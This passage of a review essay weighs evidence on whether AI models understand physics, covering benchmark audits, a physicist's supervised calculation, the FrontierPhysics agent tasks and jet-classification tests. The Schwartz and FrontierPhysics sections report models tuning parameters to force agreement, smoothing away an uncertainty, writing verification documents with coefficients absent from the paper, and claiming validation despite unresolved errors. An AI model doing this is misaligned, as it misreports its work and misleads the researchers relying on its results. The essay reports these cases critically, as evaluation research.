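The 12 errors also can't be read as an error rate, because the review could miss some of the model's mistakes. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, reviewers saw a question only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every one of up to five attempts, so they never saw a question that it got wrong four times and right once. If a question was defective, they recorded a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake. The corrected scores are a better guide. GPT-5.6-Sol failed about one in five attempts on the HLE-Physics questions that remained after the review.

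The results depend a good deal on the student reviewers' judgement. They disagreed on 56 questions, and on 22 of those they disputed whether the model was at fault. That is more than the 12 model errors they finally recorded. On HLE-Physics, the higher score comes almost entirely from dropping questions. The original 47.3% is about 95 correct answers out of 202, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%, slightly more than the model actually scored. If the reviewers were too quick to call a question defective, the corrected score is too high.

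CritPt provides firmer evidence. Marked against the specialists' own answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 challenges before any questions were reworded. Most of the rise on CritPt therefore came from the change in marking. The specialists could use AI tools to derive their answers, which might have biased them towards the models, but they had to verify the results themselves. Anthropic separately had experts correct CritPt and reported 88.4% for its Fable 5.1 model.

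The questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing also resemble the trap problems of Ran and colleagues. In one, about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four attempts used a correct principle without checking whether it applied. Textbooks teach that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, and the attempts applied this rule to the fragments' landing points. But the fragments can land at different times, so those points don't give the centre of mass at any one moment.

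The study removes much of the evidence that frontier models are bad at physics problems. It provides less evidence about how the models solve these problems, because it graded only final answers.

### Schwartz's calculation

A record of a model's work over two weeks comes from Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who also co-wrote the jet-charge paper. In December 2025 he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation, published as Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*. It concerns collisions between electrons and positrons, which also produce jets. The C-parameter describes the shape of the whole spray of particles,

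$$C = \frac{3}{2}\,\frac{\sum_{i,j} |\vec p_i|\,|\vec p_j| \sin^2\theta_{ij}}{\big(\sum_k |\vec p_k|\big)^2},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between particles $i$ and $j$. Two jets flying back to back give $C = 0$, and a perfectly even spray gives 1. Three particles can reach at most 3/4, when they have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees.

C can exceed 3/4 only if an event has a fourth particle, so the simplest calculation drops abruptly to zero at that value, called the Sudakov shoulder. The next approximation is worse, because it contains terms such as $\ln^2(C - 3/4)$ that grow without limit near the shoulder. Physicists handle these terms by resummation, which adds up the largest ones from every order of approximation and gives a smooth curve. This requires a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into one factor for the initial high-energy process, one for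 each of the three jets and one for the low-energy radiation between them.

Earlier work had covered related quantities but not the C-parameter, which needed new jet and radiation factors. The published paper derives them and compares the result with a simulation. It credits Claude with all the calculations, although Schwartz wrote that GPT solved the hardest integral.

Schwartz first asked several frontier models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and all of them failed. He then worked with Claude through text prompts alone, without editing its files or giving it his own calculations. Claude, GPT and Gemini drew up a plan of 102 tasks. By the end of the third day Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional, but Schwartz found a long list of errors in it:

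- Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of finding the mistakes behind the disagreement.
- It had left out one source of uncertainty from a plot because the effect seemed too large, and then smoothed the curve.
- It had written "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper.
- It had asserted that low-energy radiation raises $C$ in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz told it to start again from scratch, it found that the increase depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane of the three jets.
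- The factorization formula, on which everything else depended, was wrong. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system.

Schwartz needed hours to confirm the last of these. He then told Claude which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet factor from first principles. Claude did so and corrected the results that followed. He also had to tell it which standard checks to make, although it carried out each one in about five minutes. GPT and Gemini caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

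The paper took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student, the level at which he placed Claude.

The wrong factorization formula is the most useful detail for deciding between the two views. Claude first reused a formula that looked suitable, as the surface view predicts. After a prompt showed where the mistake was without giving the answer, Claude derived the correct formula, as the mechanism view predicts. It could reason from the physics but hadn't noticed that it needed to. This is one case with an expert in charge, so it can't show how often a model notices this without help.

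The model is also a year old. Kagan-Kans reports that in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a physicist's PhD thesis, which had taken the physicist a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. However, the thesis may have been in Claude's training data.

### FrontierPhysics

The strongest evidence against the mechanism view comes from longer and less defined tasks. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such tasks, built from research that 42 physicists had done themselves. An agent receives a short description of the project, as a student might from a supervisor, and has up to ten hours to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. To pass, the agent must produce numerical results that satisfy a set of automatic tests and a paper that meets every essential requirement on a list written by the physicist. A second AI agent judges the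 paper.

Each agent tried every task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). Its numerical results passed in 46% of attempts, so many of its failures came from the written paper or from how it had done the research.

Physicists then examined all 168 attempts by a different model, GPT-6 Astra, and assigned one or more causes to each failure. They concluded that nine attempts had failed because of faults in the tasks or the grading, which raised the model's passes from 25 to 34. The table gives the most common causes as shares of the 143 attempts first marked as failures. The shares add up to more than 100% because an attempt can have several causes.

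| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of rigour | 48% | A program for galaxy data reported a precise distance scale even when the data contained no sign of one |
| Missing expert intuition | 34% | In an analysis of errors in an atom experiment, the agent ignored the decay of the excited atoms |
| Weak use of the literature | 27% | Papers on aligning a sample omitted key work on electron optics |
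| Not following instructions | 26% | Agents told to apply their model to other problems used a different method |

A task about how a polymer scatters radiation shows several of these causes together. The agents adopted a wrong rule for a sign early on. When their results didn't fit, they kept the rule and tuned other parameters. They then said they had validated the model, although their appendix described the unresolved problem. Claude had done much the same with Schwartz's plots.

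Wrong physics was less common. The auditors labelled it in roughly one in six failed attempts and concluded that reasoning and judgement were bigger weaknesses than physics knowledge.

This result partly supports both views. An agent that has the right equations but tests its assumptions with a method that relies on them can't discover that they are wrong. Mechanistic reasoning requires both deriving a result and comparing it with the data, and these agents were much worse at the comparison. On the other hand, a low pass rate is weak evidence of checklist matching, because the test also penalises poor literature reviews and missed instructions. Few physicists would pass tasks from nine fields in ten hours each, though the study didn't measure this.

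Researchers who stress the models' strengths report similar problems. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026), one of the leaders of the Yale study, says that models working on a research project still drift, forget what they have established and struggle to choose the next step. Ansari and colleagues also tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

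### From derivation to classification

The physics needed for jet tagging is much easier than the physics in these studies. Deriving the opening-angle rule takes one line of algebra, and a model that can adapt black-hole equations from five dimensions to four can do that. If a model labels a jet badly, the cause is probably not a lack of physics knowledge.

But classification works in the opposite direction from most derivations, because it goes from the data to the cause. The only TheoPhysEval problem that GPT-6 Astra missed was also of this kind. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the agents solved it. This is thin evidence, since the problem also involved a play on words. Jet tagging is easier in one respect, because a model can work through all ten JetClass labels in turn, much as shower deconstruction does for two.

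The comparison is harder to do well because it has to allow for chance resemblances. The galaxy program in FrontierPhysics failed at a similar step because it reported a signal whether or not one was present.

FrontierPhysics also has two tasks closer to particle physics. All three attempts at an inverse problem about cosmic-ray air showers failed, and the auditors blamed missing intuition. In a search for neutrino sources, all three attempts got the science right, but two failed for other reasons, such as a results table that contradicted the agent's own fit. Two tasks are too few to show whether models reason worse from data than from equations.

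A bigger difficulty is that a model has to derive something to solve a new theoretical problem, whereas it can label most jets with a checklist. Solving such a problem therefore shows that a model could classify jets from the physics, but not that it does. Schwartz found that Claude used a ready-made formula until he told it to derive one, which suggests that a model may not work from the physics even when it can.

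The test conditions also differ. Chandra and colleagues ran most models at their highest reasoning level and gave them up to eight hours for most problems, with tools to run calculations. An agent with that much time could build its own jet classifier. A model that must label thousands of jets, with a short answer for each, has much less room to reason, so it may rely on a checklist even if it is capable of more.

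## The case that classification accuracy cannot decide the question

On the ability view, understanding a phenomenon means having abilities such as explaining it and working out what would happen if conditions changed. Classification accuracy doesn't measure those abilities. Supporters of this view draw on an account of understanding from the philosophy of science and on a statistical theorem about the best possible classifier.

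### De Regt's account of understanding

Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, thought that understanding was a subjective, psychological by-product of research, and that philosophers of science could ignore it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts how Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks replied with a theory of understanding based on how scientists actually work.

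In the 2023 talk *Examining the Scientific Understanding of Large Language Models in Particle Physics*, the particle physicist Sascha Caron gives de Regt's two criteria. A person understands a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to a scientist if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who finds the theory of top decay intelligible can say at once that a faster top quark leaves a narrower jet. Intelligibility therefore depends on the scientist's skills as well as the theory.

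This is close to the expert intuition that the FrontierPhysics auditors found missing in about a third of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts, and which an agent can lack even when it calculates correctly.

De Regt developed his account to describe human understanding, and he mentions mental representations in it as well as skills. He says an AI system can't understand anything in this sense if mental states are part of the definition, but perhaps it can if behaviour is what counts.

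### What, why and what if

Caron, de Regt, Kristian Barman and Tom Claassen define understanding by behaviour, as an agent's ability to reason about the things it investigates and to manipulate them. They treat it as a matter of degree. On their account, an agent understands a phenomenon better the more completely it represents the phenomenon, the better it can explain it, and the more relevant counterfactual inferences (conclusions about what would happen if something were different) it can make.

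They propose three types of question to measure this. Caron's example is a pendulum, with ten questions of each type. The jet questions in the last column are analogues and don't come from the talk.

| Type | Points | Pendulum | Jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 1 | What is the formula for a pendulum? | What is the mass of a top quark? |
| Why | 3 | Why is the period of this pendulum 2 seconds? | Why does this jet have three prongs? |
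| What if | 6 | What would happen if the string length doubled? | What would happen to the prongs if the top quark were twice as heavy? |

A perfect score is 100 points, and a model that knew every fact but could do nothing else would get 10. Labelling a jet answers a what-question (what started it?), so even flawless labelling would fall in the row of the table worth the fewest points.

What-if questions count the most because of an argument in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025). Understanding something scientifically means being able to use an explanation of it. Using an explanation requires working out what follows under other conditions, so questions about other conditions can test for understanding. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) gives an example: a person with no basic grasp of the atmosphere's structure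 and chemistry can't answer counterfactual questions about global warming.

### Objections to the questions

A model may have memorised the answers. Textbooks explain that doubling the length of a pendulum's string multiplies its period by $\sqrt{2}$. Caron therefore recommends questions whose answers no one can look up. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2025) accept in *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* that a model can also reach a right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, but they argue that this becomes less likely as the questions grow in number and complexity. That seems right for independent questions, but a hundred variations on one familiar problem would add little evidence.

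The number of points for each question type is also open to dispute. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) groups what-if questions with how-questions and ranks why-questions above both, on the grounds that explaining why something happened requires mentally undoing it and simulating an alternative. The choice of points can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer every what-question correctly, but one also answers eight why-questions and four what-if questions, while the other answers four why-questions and eight what-if questions. They score 58 and 70 with Caron's points, and 70 and 58 if the why and what-if points are swapped. In the newer benchmark, experts rate the difficulty of each question, and there are no fixed points per type.

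A deeper objection is that the first condition requires a representation of the phenomenon, while the test records only answers. Anyone who thinks understanding needs a mental state will reject the test whatever the score. Examiners also judge students by their answers, but they usually ask for the working too. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) applies this idea to language models by grading the causal steps as well as the final answer in a benchmark of 220 open what-if questions, 113 of them about science and technology.

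An example in Caron's talk shows why the steps matter. Caron asked GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, why the Higgs boson doesn't decay directly to photons, and offered four options. The model chose the one that gives the photon "only a small direct coupling" to the Higgs. It then explained that there is no direct coupling, because the photon has no mass, and that the decay goes through heavier particles such as the top quark. This explanation was right, but it ruled out the option the model had chosen. After three more questions, the model switched to the option about the photon's properties. An accuracy score would have counted the first answer as a plain failure, despite the correct explanation.

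### The likelihood ratio

The statistical argument doesn't depend on any definition of understanding. Let $x$ stand for everything measured about a jet, and let $p(x|A)$ be the probability that a jet of class $A$ produces exactly those measurements. The best way to separate class $A$ from class $B$ is to rank jets by the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p(x|A)}{p(x|B)} .$$

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test separates two hypotheses better than the likelihood ratio. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) state that, for any share of $A$ jets a tagger keeps, selecting jets by any other quantity would not let through fewer $B$ jets.

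Accepting jets with measurements $x$ lets in a fraction $p(x|A)$ of the jets the physicist wants and a fraction $p(x|B)$ of the ones they don't. To keep as many wanted jets as possible for a fixed limit on the fraction of unwanted ones, the tagger should accept the jets with the highest ratio $p(x|A)/p(x|B)$ first.

Causes don't appear anywhere in the ratio. If the signs $s_1, s_2, \dots$ occur independently within each class, its logarithm is a sum,

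$$\log\frac{p(x|A)}{p(x|B)} = \sum_i \log\frac{p(s_i|A)}{p(s_i|B)} ,$$

which is a checklist with a weight for each sign. In the earlier worked example, having three prongs favours a top quark by about 100 to 1 and a pair mass near that of the W boson by about 2 to 1, so together they favour it by 200 to 1. Anyone could get the same number by counting simulated jets. Simply counting the signs does worse because it gives the strong sign and the weak one equal weight. If the signs depend on one another, the classifier needs the frequencies of their combinations, but these too can come from counting.

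A physicist can also derive the ratio. *Systematic Interpretability and the Likelihood for Boosted Top Quark Identification* (Larkoski, 2024) does this from QCD for top jets and jets from bottom quarks. It starts with the probabilities of the three-prong arrangements, then corrects for the emission of another gluon. Someone who counted perfectly and someone who derived the ratio perfectly would have the same function and would give every jet the same label.

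Supporters of the mechanism view can object that there are too many possible cases to count. *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (Pang, Faroughy and colleagues, 2025) describes a jet by its 40 most energetic particles and sorts each into one of 36,000 cells, which allows more than $10^{130}$ different jets. A good classifier therefore has to find a compact rule, and that rule might have to reflect the physics. Specialist taggers do find good rules from labelled jets alone, but we have to look inside the taggers to tell what those rules represent.

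The argument also applies only to jets from a fixed population. If the W boson became heavier, accuracy could distinguish the person who counted from the one who derived, but an ordinary test set doesn't contain jets from a heavier W boson.

### A worked example with quarks and gluons

Classifying jets as quark or gluon shows how much accuracy and understanding can differ. A physicist needs only the 9/4 ratio between gluon and quark radiation to predict how well a simple tagger will work.

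Take a tagger that keeps a jet if its mass, relative to its momentum, is below some cut. To a first approximation, a single emission sets the mass, so a jet passes only if it has had no emission strong enough to exceed the cut. Emissions are roughly independent, and the chance of having none is $e^{-\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the average number. That average is the colour factor, $C_F = 4/3$ for a quark and $C_A = 3$ for a gluon, times a function $r$ that depends on the cut and is the same for both. If $f$ is the fraction of quark jets that pass, then

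$$f = e^{-C_F r}, \qquad \text{fraction of gluon jets that pass} = e^{-C_A r} = f^{\,C_A/C_F} = f^{\,9/4} .$$

A cut that keeps 50% of quark jets therefore keeps 21% of gluon jets. This result does not depend on the function $r$, and *Systematics of quark/gluon tagging* (2017) points out that every observable of this kind must therefore perform equally well. *Gaining (Mutual) Information about Quark/Gluon Discrimination* (2014) uses this to explain why so many quark-gluon observables give similar results. In simulations for *Casimir Meets Poisson* (2017), the jet mass roughly followed the predicted curve.

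Physicists often summarise a tagger by its area under the curve, or AUC, as *Jets at electron-positron colliders* (2025) describes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen quark jet looks more quark-like to the tagger than a randomly chosen gluon jet. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here it is

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \int_0^1 f^{\,9/4}\,df = 1 - \frac{4}{13} = \frac{9}{13} \approx 0.69 .$$

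With equal numbers of quark and gluon jets, the best cut keeps 52% of the quark jets and 23% of the gluon jets, and labels 65% of all jets correctly.

Trained taggers do much better. *Patch Hierarchical Attention Transformer for Efficient Particle Jet Tagging* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUC of 0.920 and an accuracy of 84.9% for the Particle Transformer on a standard quark-gluon dataset. LorentzNet, a network with the symmetries of relativity built in, has an AUC of 0.916. The paper's own small network, designed to run within microseconds, has an AUC of 0.893.

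The main reason is that a jet contains many emissions. *New Angles on Energy Correlation Functions* (2016) explains that the ratio 9/4 limits how well any observable that depends on one emission can separate quark jets from gluon jets, and that observables sensitive to several emissions can exceed this limit. Suppose emissions are independent and a tagger simply counts them. If quark jets average one emission and gluon jets average 2.25, the AUC is 0.75. If the averages are 4 and 9, the AUC rises to 0.92, although the ratio is still 9/4. Real emissions are not fully independent, so the match with the Particle Transformer is a coincidence, but the example shows how much a tagger gains from using the whole jet.

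Some of the 0.92 may also come from the simulation, because Pythia generated the jets in this dataset and tends to exaggerate the difference between quarks and gluons.

A physicist who uses the mass cut can explain every step and say what would change if the colour factors were different. The Particle Transformer only outputs class scores, yet it is 20 percentage points more accurate. The physicist could classify more accurately by also using the particle count, but would then rely less on derivation. An extra particle with almost no energy changes the count by one, and *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the standard calculation method fails for such quantities. Physicists need other methods for the count, and they often take its distribution from simulations, as a network does.

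### How close taggers come to the limit

No one can write down $p(x|A)$ for JetClass, because the simulation produces jets without giving their probabilities. Geuskens and colleagues therefore trained a network that generates jets one particle at a time, much as a language model generates words, and assigns an exact probability to every jet it makes. They generated top and QCD jets this way, trained several leading taggers on them and compared the taggers with the exact likelihood ratio.

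The taggers fell well short of the optimum, which is the likelihood ratio. When both kept half of the top jets, the best tagger let through one QCD jet in about 550, while the likelihood ratio let through one in about 3,300. Increasing the training set from one million to ten million jets of each class helped little. The tagger matched the optimum when the researchers used only the first one or two particles of each jet, but began to fall behind when they used more than five.

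Pang and colleagues argue that the gap comes from the generator. They built an improved version of it and found an even larger gap. They then tried a different kind of generator, EPiC-FM, which handles all the particles of a jet together instead of sorting them into cells. A leading tagger came within a factor of two of the optimum on EPiC-FM's jets.

To find out which generator was misleading, they trained the word-by-word type on jets from EPiC-FM, for which they could calculate the true ratio. The copied top and QCD jets appeared far easier to separate than the originals, so the copying had added differences between the two kinds that weren't there before.

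Pang and colleagues suspect that the generator had partly memorised its training jets. They also show that a small change in the distributions is enough to inflate the result. In their toy example, two bell-shaped distributions in ten dimensions are one unit apart along each axis. Moving each outwards by 0.1 along every axis changes it only slightly, but cuts the background that gets through at 50% signal efficiency by a factor of about ten.

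Their test is convincing evidence that the first estimate was too high. It doesn't prove that taggers have reached the limit, because EPiC-FM is also an imperfect copy of JetClass, and a classifier could partly distinguish its jets from the originals. Pang and colleagues say that their generator and tagger might both miss the same subtle features.

Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, extended the original method to other jets. The gap was much smaller for W and Z bosons and for Higgs bosons that decay to gluons, and in some cases it nearly vanished, but it was still large for top quarks. They saw no conventional overfitting in the training curves they present, which is some evidence against the memorisation theory. However, they accept that the estimated limit can depend on the generator, and they don't offer a definitive value.

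Larkoski does not take sides in his 2026 lectures but gives a rough estimate from the physics. A QCD jet that contains a bottom quark should pass every requirement for a top jet about once in 1,000 to 10,000 cases, which is roughly the range modern taggers reach. The estimate is too coarse to resolve a factor of six. Together, the studies suggest that taggers are close to the limit for several kinds of jet, but the question is still open for top quarks. Where they are close to the limit, training on labelled examples has been enough to get nearly all the achievable accuracy.

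### Why perfect understanding still leaves errors

Quantum processes are random, so different particles can produce the same jet. A physicist with a complete theory would know the probability of each origin but not which one was correct. In Larkoski's 2024 simulation of very fast jets containing a bottom hadron, 1.3% of the jets from bottom quarks passed both the top-mass and W-mass requirements, while only 63% of the real top jets did.

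How much overlap remains depends on the physics. A Higgs boson has no colour charge, so when a very fast one decays to two bottom quarks, the quarks radiate gluons only in the region around themselves. A gluon that splits into two bottom quarks also radiates outside that region. Larkoski shows that, in the limit of infinite energy, this difference is enough to identify the Higgs boson with certainty. Top and bottom quarks carry the same colour charge, so their radiation at wide angles looks the same, and their distributions overlap even at infinite energy. This result concerns the flow of energy, and Larkoski notes that other information, such as electric charge or particle count, might reduce the overlap.

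The right label also depends on how common the classes are. If a jet's two signs favour a top quark by 200 to 1 and the classes are equally common, "top" is the best label and is wrong in about one case in 200. But Larkoski estimates that pairs of ordinary jets are about 500 times as common as pairs of top quarks at a transverse momentum of 1 TeV. With those odds, the probability of a top quark is $200/(200+500)$, or 29%. A physicist who reasons perfectly from those two signs would then answer "QCD" and be wrong 29% of the time.

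For all ten JetClass classes, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, estimated how well a tagger could do with unlimited data and size. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss with

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training jets. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $L_\infty$ remains. With full information on up to 128 particles it was 0.32, the loss of a classifier that always gives the correct class a probability of 73%. With only the momenta and directions of 40 particles it was 0.74, which corresponds to 48%. These values are extrapolations for one type of network, so the true floor could be lower.

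The difference between 0.32 and 0.74 matters for language models because their prompts often include only a few observables. Understanding the physics cannot recover information that the prompt leaves out. A fair comparison therefore sets a model's score against the best score possible from the same observables, which may be well below that of a specialist tagger with access to every particle.

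## What zero-shot classification tests have found

Researchers have published very few tests in which a general-purpose model labels jets without training for the task. The most detailed, by Zhang and colleagues (September 2026), used small open models and images of JetClass jets. Tests on astronomical data help interpret its results because they cover stronger models and record some of the models' reasoning.

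### A jet as a four-panel image

Zhang and colleagues drew each jet as a square colour image, 224 pixels wide, with four panels that use the same map of angles. Each panel can hold three different quantities, one each in the red, green and blue channels.

| Panel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | all particles | charged particles | neutral particles |
| Particle type | charged hadrons | neutral hadrons | photons, electrons and muons |
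| Displacement | track displacement across the beam | track displacement along the beam | number of clearly displaced tracks |
| Charge | positive tracks | negative tracks | local imbalance between the two |

They centred each jet, turned it to a standard orientation and blurred every particle into a small spot, which raised the share of non-empty pixels from 0.2% to about 10%. They also rescaled the brightness within each panel, which makes faint particles visible but removes most of the information about the jet's total momentum. Without that information, masses are harder to work out. For example, by the opening-angle rule, two prongs 0.32 apart could come from a W boson with 500 GeV of momentum or a Higgs boson with about 780 GeV.

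### The zero-shot scores

The strict prompt was only "What is the JetClass truth label?" The longer prompt listed the ten labels and included an instruction not to explain the answer. Neither prompt included an explanation of the panels or colours.

The four models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and two Google models, PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 4, all with only a few billion parameters. The table gives their results on the 24,000 test jets. Recall is the share of a class's jets that the model labels correctly, averaged here over the ten classes. The classes are equally common, so it equals accuracy. The $F_1$ score combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the jets given a label that really belong to that class:

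$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

It is also an average over the classes.

| Model | Strict: recall (%) | Strict: unusable answers (%) | Labels listed: recall (%) | Labels listed: $F_1$ (%) | Labels listed: unusable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.00 | 99.78 | 9.88 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.97 | 88.12 | 10.57 | 2.87 | 0.00 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 0.00 | 100.00 | 3.33 | 1.48 | 64.94 |
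| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.00 | 99.91 | 10.00 | 1.83 | 0.00 |

The strict version mainly tested whether the models could guess the label names, and they couldn't. With the labels listed, three models scored close to the chance level of 10%. PaliGemma scored only 3.33% because just about 35% of its answers were usable. Roughly 9.5% of those usable answers were correct, which is also close to chance.

The $F_1$ scores show that the models weren't guessing at random, which would have given an $F_1$ of about 10%. A model that gives every jet the same label also has a recall of 10%, but its $F_1$ is 18% for that class and zero for the other nine, an average of 1.8%. Gemma 4's results match this almost exactly. The two Qwen models must also have relied heavily on one or two labels.

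The result is poor evidence that the models match surface features. A model that did so would change its answers when the features changed, but these models' answers hardly changed. The models seem to have extracted almost no information from the images.

A particle physicist who saw the images without a key would struggle too, since nothing in them indicates that blue in one panel stands for displaced tracks. The ban on explanations also kept the models from working through the problem in their answers. Some models of this size do know basic particle physics when tested in words. Sulc (2025) measured how well small open models predicted different versions of a sentence. Most did best on versions that put the strength of the strong force close to its measured value, and they correctly classed baryons as fermions and mesons as bosons. A model can memorise such facts without being able to reason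 about a jet, but these results show that a failure on unexplained images need not come from ignorance of physics.

### What training changed

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models on labelled jets, using a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. After 50,000 jets, recall was between 65.8% and 70.3%. After 200,000, which is 0.2% of the JetClass training set, it was between 72.2% and 75.05%, with Gemma 4 scoring highest. The images therefore contained enough information to classify most jets.

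PaliGemma was trained five times on 50,000 jets, with different panels blacked out, to find out which panels mattered. These are the recalls for all ten classes together and for three individual classes.

| Panels shown | All classes (%) | Hbb (%) | Hqql (%) | Zqq (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.5 | 29.5 | 76.2 | 19.5 |
| Momentum, type | 61.3 | 34.3 | 87.2 | 22.5 |
| Momentum, type, displacement | 67.5 | 70.0 | 90.5 | 25.3 |
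| Momentum, type, charge | 62.8 | 34.3 | 86.7 | 34.2 |
| All four | 68.8 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 33.8 |

The improvements match what would be expected from the physics. Displacement information doubled the recall for Higgs bosons that decay to b quarks, which form hadrons that travel a few millimetres before decaying. Particle type helped with Hqql, which contains an electron or muon. The charge panel helped with Z bosons, even though ATLAS had found that jet charge separates W from Z bosons poorly when positive and negative W bosons are mixed. This may be because the panel's blue channel shows the size of the local charge imbalance, regardless of sign.

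This experiment shows which panels hold the information but can't show how a model uses it. A classifier that only counted how often each pattern occurs would gain from the same panels. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their trained model captures "the physics of the jet rather than a surface-level classification shortcut". They base this on a second task, in which the model named six properties of each jet and Gemma 4 averaged 93.3%.

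That conclusion goes too far, because a model can learn to produce all six properties without representing a decay. Two of them, the particle's family and its type of decay, follow directly from the label. The other four come from fixed formulas applied to the pixels. For example, the "charge balance" compares the total red with the total green in the charge panel.

The trained models also did badly at first on JetClass-II, a newer dataset with a wider range of simulated jets. On three broad classes, where chance is 33.3%, Gemma 4 scored 56.4% and PaliGemma 34.2%. PaliGemma labelled almost every jet QCD, the only one of the three labels it had seen in training. Both models reached about 71% after training on 3,000 of the new jets. The new label names may explain much of the initial failure, so the low initial scores are only weak evidence that the models had learned patterns specific to JetClass.

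### Frontier models and jets

The closest thing to a zero-shot jet test of frontier models comes from a company promoting its own model. SuperSymmetry Technologies' *BigBang-Proton Technical Report* (2025) compares several systems on classifying jets into 11 types, where random guessing would score 9.1%. GPT-5 scored 16.4% and Grok 4 scored 11.8%. The company's model, which had been trained on jet data, scored 51.3%, and the Particle Transformer scored 56.7%.

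The company calls the scores of GPT-5 and Grok 4 near-random. Luck could produce GPT-5's 16.4% on a few dozen jets but almost never on a thousand, so whether the label is fair to GPT-5 depends on the number of jets tested. The company also had little reason to look for the prompt that worked best for its rivals' models.

Both models date from 2025, and no one seems to have published a zero-shot jet test of a 2026 frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra. The existing jet results therefore come from models too small or too old to represent the current frontier.

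### Perception, computation and physics

When a model does get a jet wrong, the cause could be one of three kinds of failure:

- In a perception failure, the model misreads the input. It might take displaced tracks for neutral particles, or skip a line in a long list of numbers.
- In a computation failure, it reads the input correctly but makes a mistake in the arithmetic. Finding the mass of a jet with 40 particles means adding up 40 energies and 120 components of momentum, which is easy to get wrong without a calculator.
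- In a physics failure, it has the correct mass, prongs and displacements but draws the wrong conclusion about what produced them.

Only a physics failure is direct evidence against the view that models understand the physics. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of failure, so a test has to change the input's surface features while keeping the physics the same, or do the reverse.

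*A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on more than 4,100 astronomical cases. Most of the tasks involved active galactic nuclei, which are bright galaxy centres where a black hole is drawing in gas. The main prompts contained written guidance but no solved examples.

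In one task, models sorted light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time, into five classes. They received the same measurements either as a plot or as a table of numbers. Every model was more accurate with tables, by up to 23 percentage points. Because only the format differed, much of the models' trouble with plots was perceptual. For the same reason, a zero-shot score on jet images could understate what a model knows.

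The models also analysed spectra, which show how much light an object emits at each wavelength. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at identifying whether two particular hydrogen lines were present, with 82.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.4% on whether the lines were broad, which indicates fast-moving gas near a black hole. Gemini had the best score when the models had to choose among four types of galaxy by comparing the strengths of several lines, but it was only 55.8%. That step requires careful measurement and division as well as physics, so we can't tell from the lower score which of the three failed.

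Ren and colleagues also tried helping the models by describing the features to look for or explaining the physical mechanisms behind them. Explaining the mechanisms gave the most balanced results on galaxy images, while describing the features worked better on light curves with few measurements. These results are hard to count as evidence for either physical understanding or surface matching, because a model that already knows a mechanism gains little from reading about it.

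Accuracy can also overstate understanding. An astronomer checked a sample of correct answers about spectra and found that an average of 26% included invalid or inconsistent physics.

Models have a similar problem with diagrams in particle physics. *FeynmanBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on Feynman diagrams, in which lines stand for particles and the points where they meet stand for interactions. The models identified 70% to 95% of the individual parts but scored only 13% to 17% on reconstructing how the parts connect, and almost zero on deriving the full formula. Because a model that gets the connections wrong will derive the wrong formula however good its physics is, the near-zero score doesn't measure physics alone.

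### Two kinds of flare

Perception failures can also occur when the data is given as text. In *Benchmarking And Behavioral Study of LLMs For Time-Series Analysis*, the astronomer Itai Sfaradi gave models light curves as text and asked them to distinguish tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears a star apart, from type Ia supernovae, in which a white dwarf explodes. The prompt listed times and brightnesses in green and red light and asked for a one-word answer. It included no solved examples or description of either class.

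Before the main test, Sfaradi found that small changes in how he wrote the numbers made a large difference:

- All the models struggled with magnitudes, the astronomers' scale, which is logarithmic and gives brighter objects smaller numbers. They handled ordinary brightness values much better.
- Writing 5E-20 instead of $5 \times 10^{-20}$ improved their grasp of the numbers.
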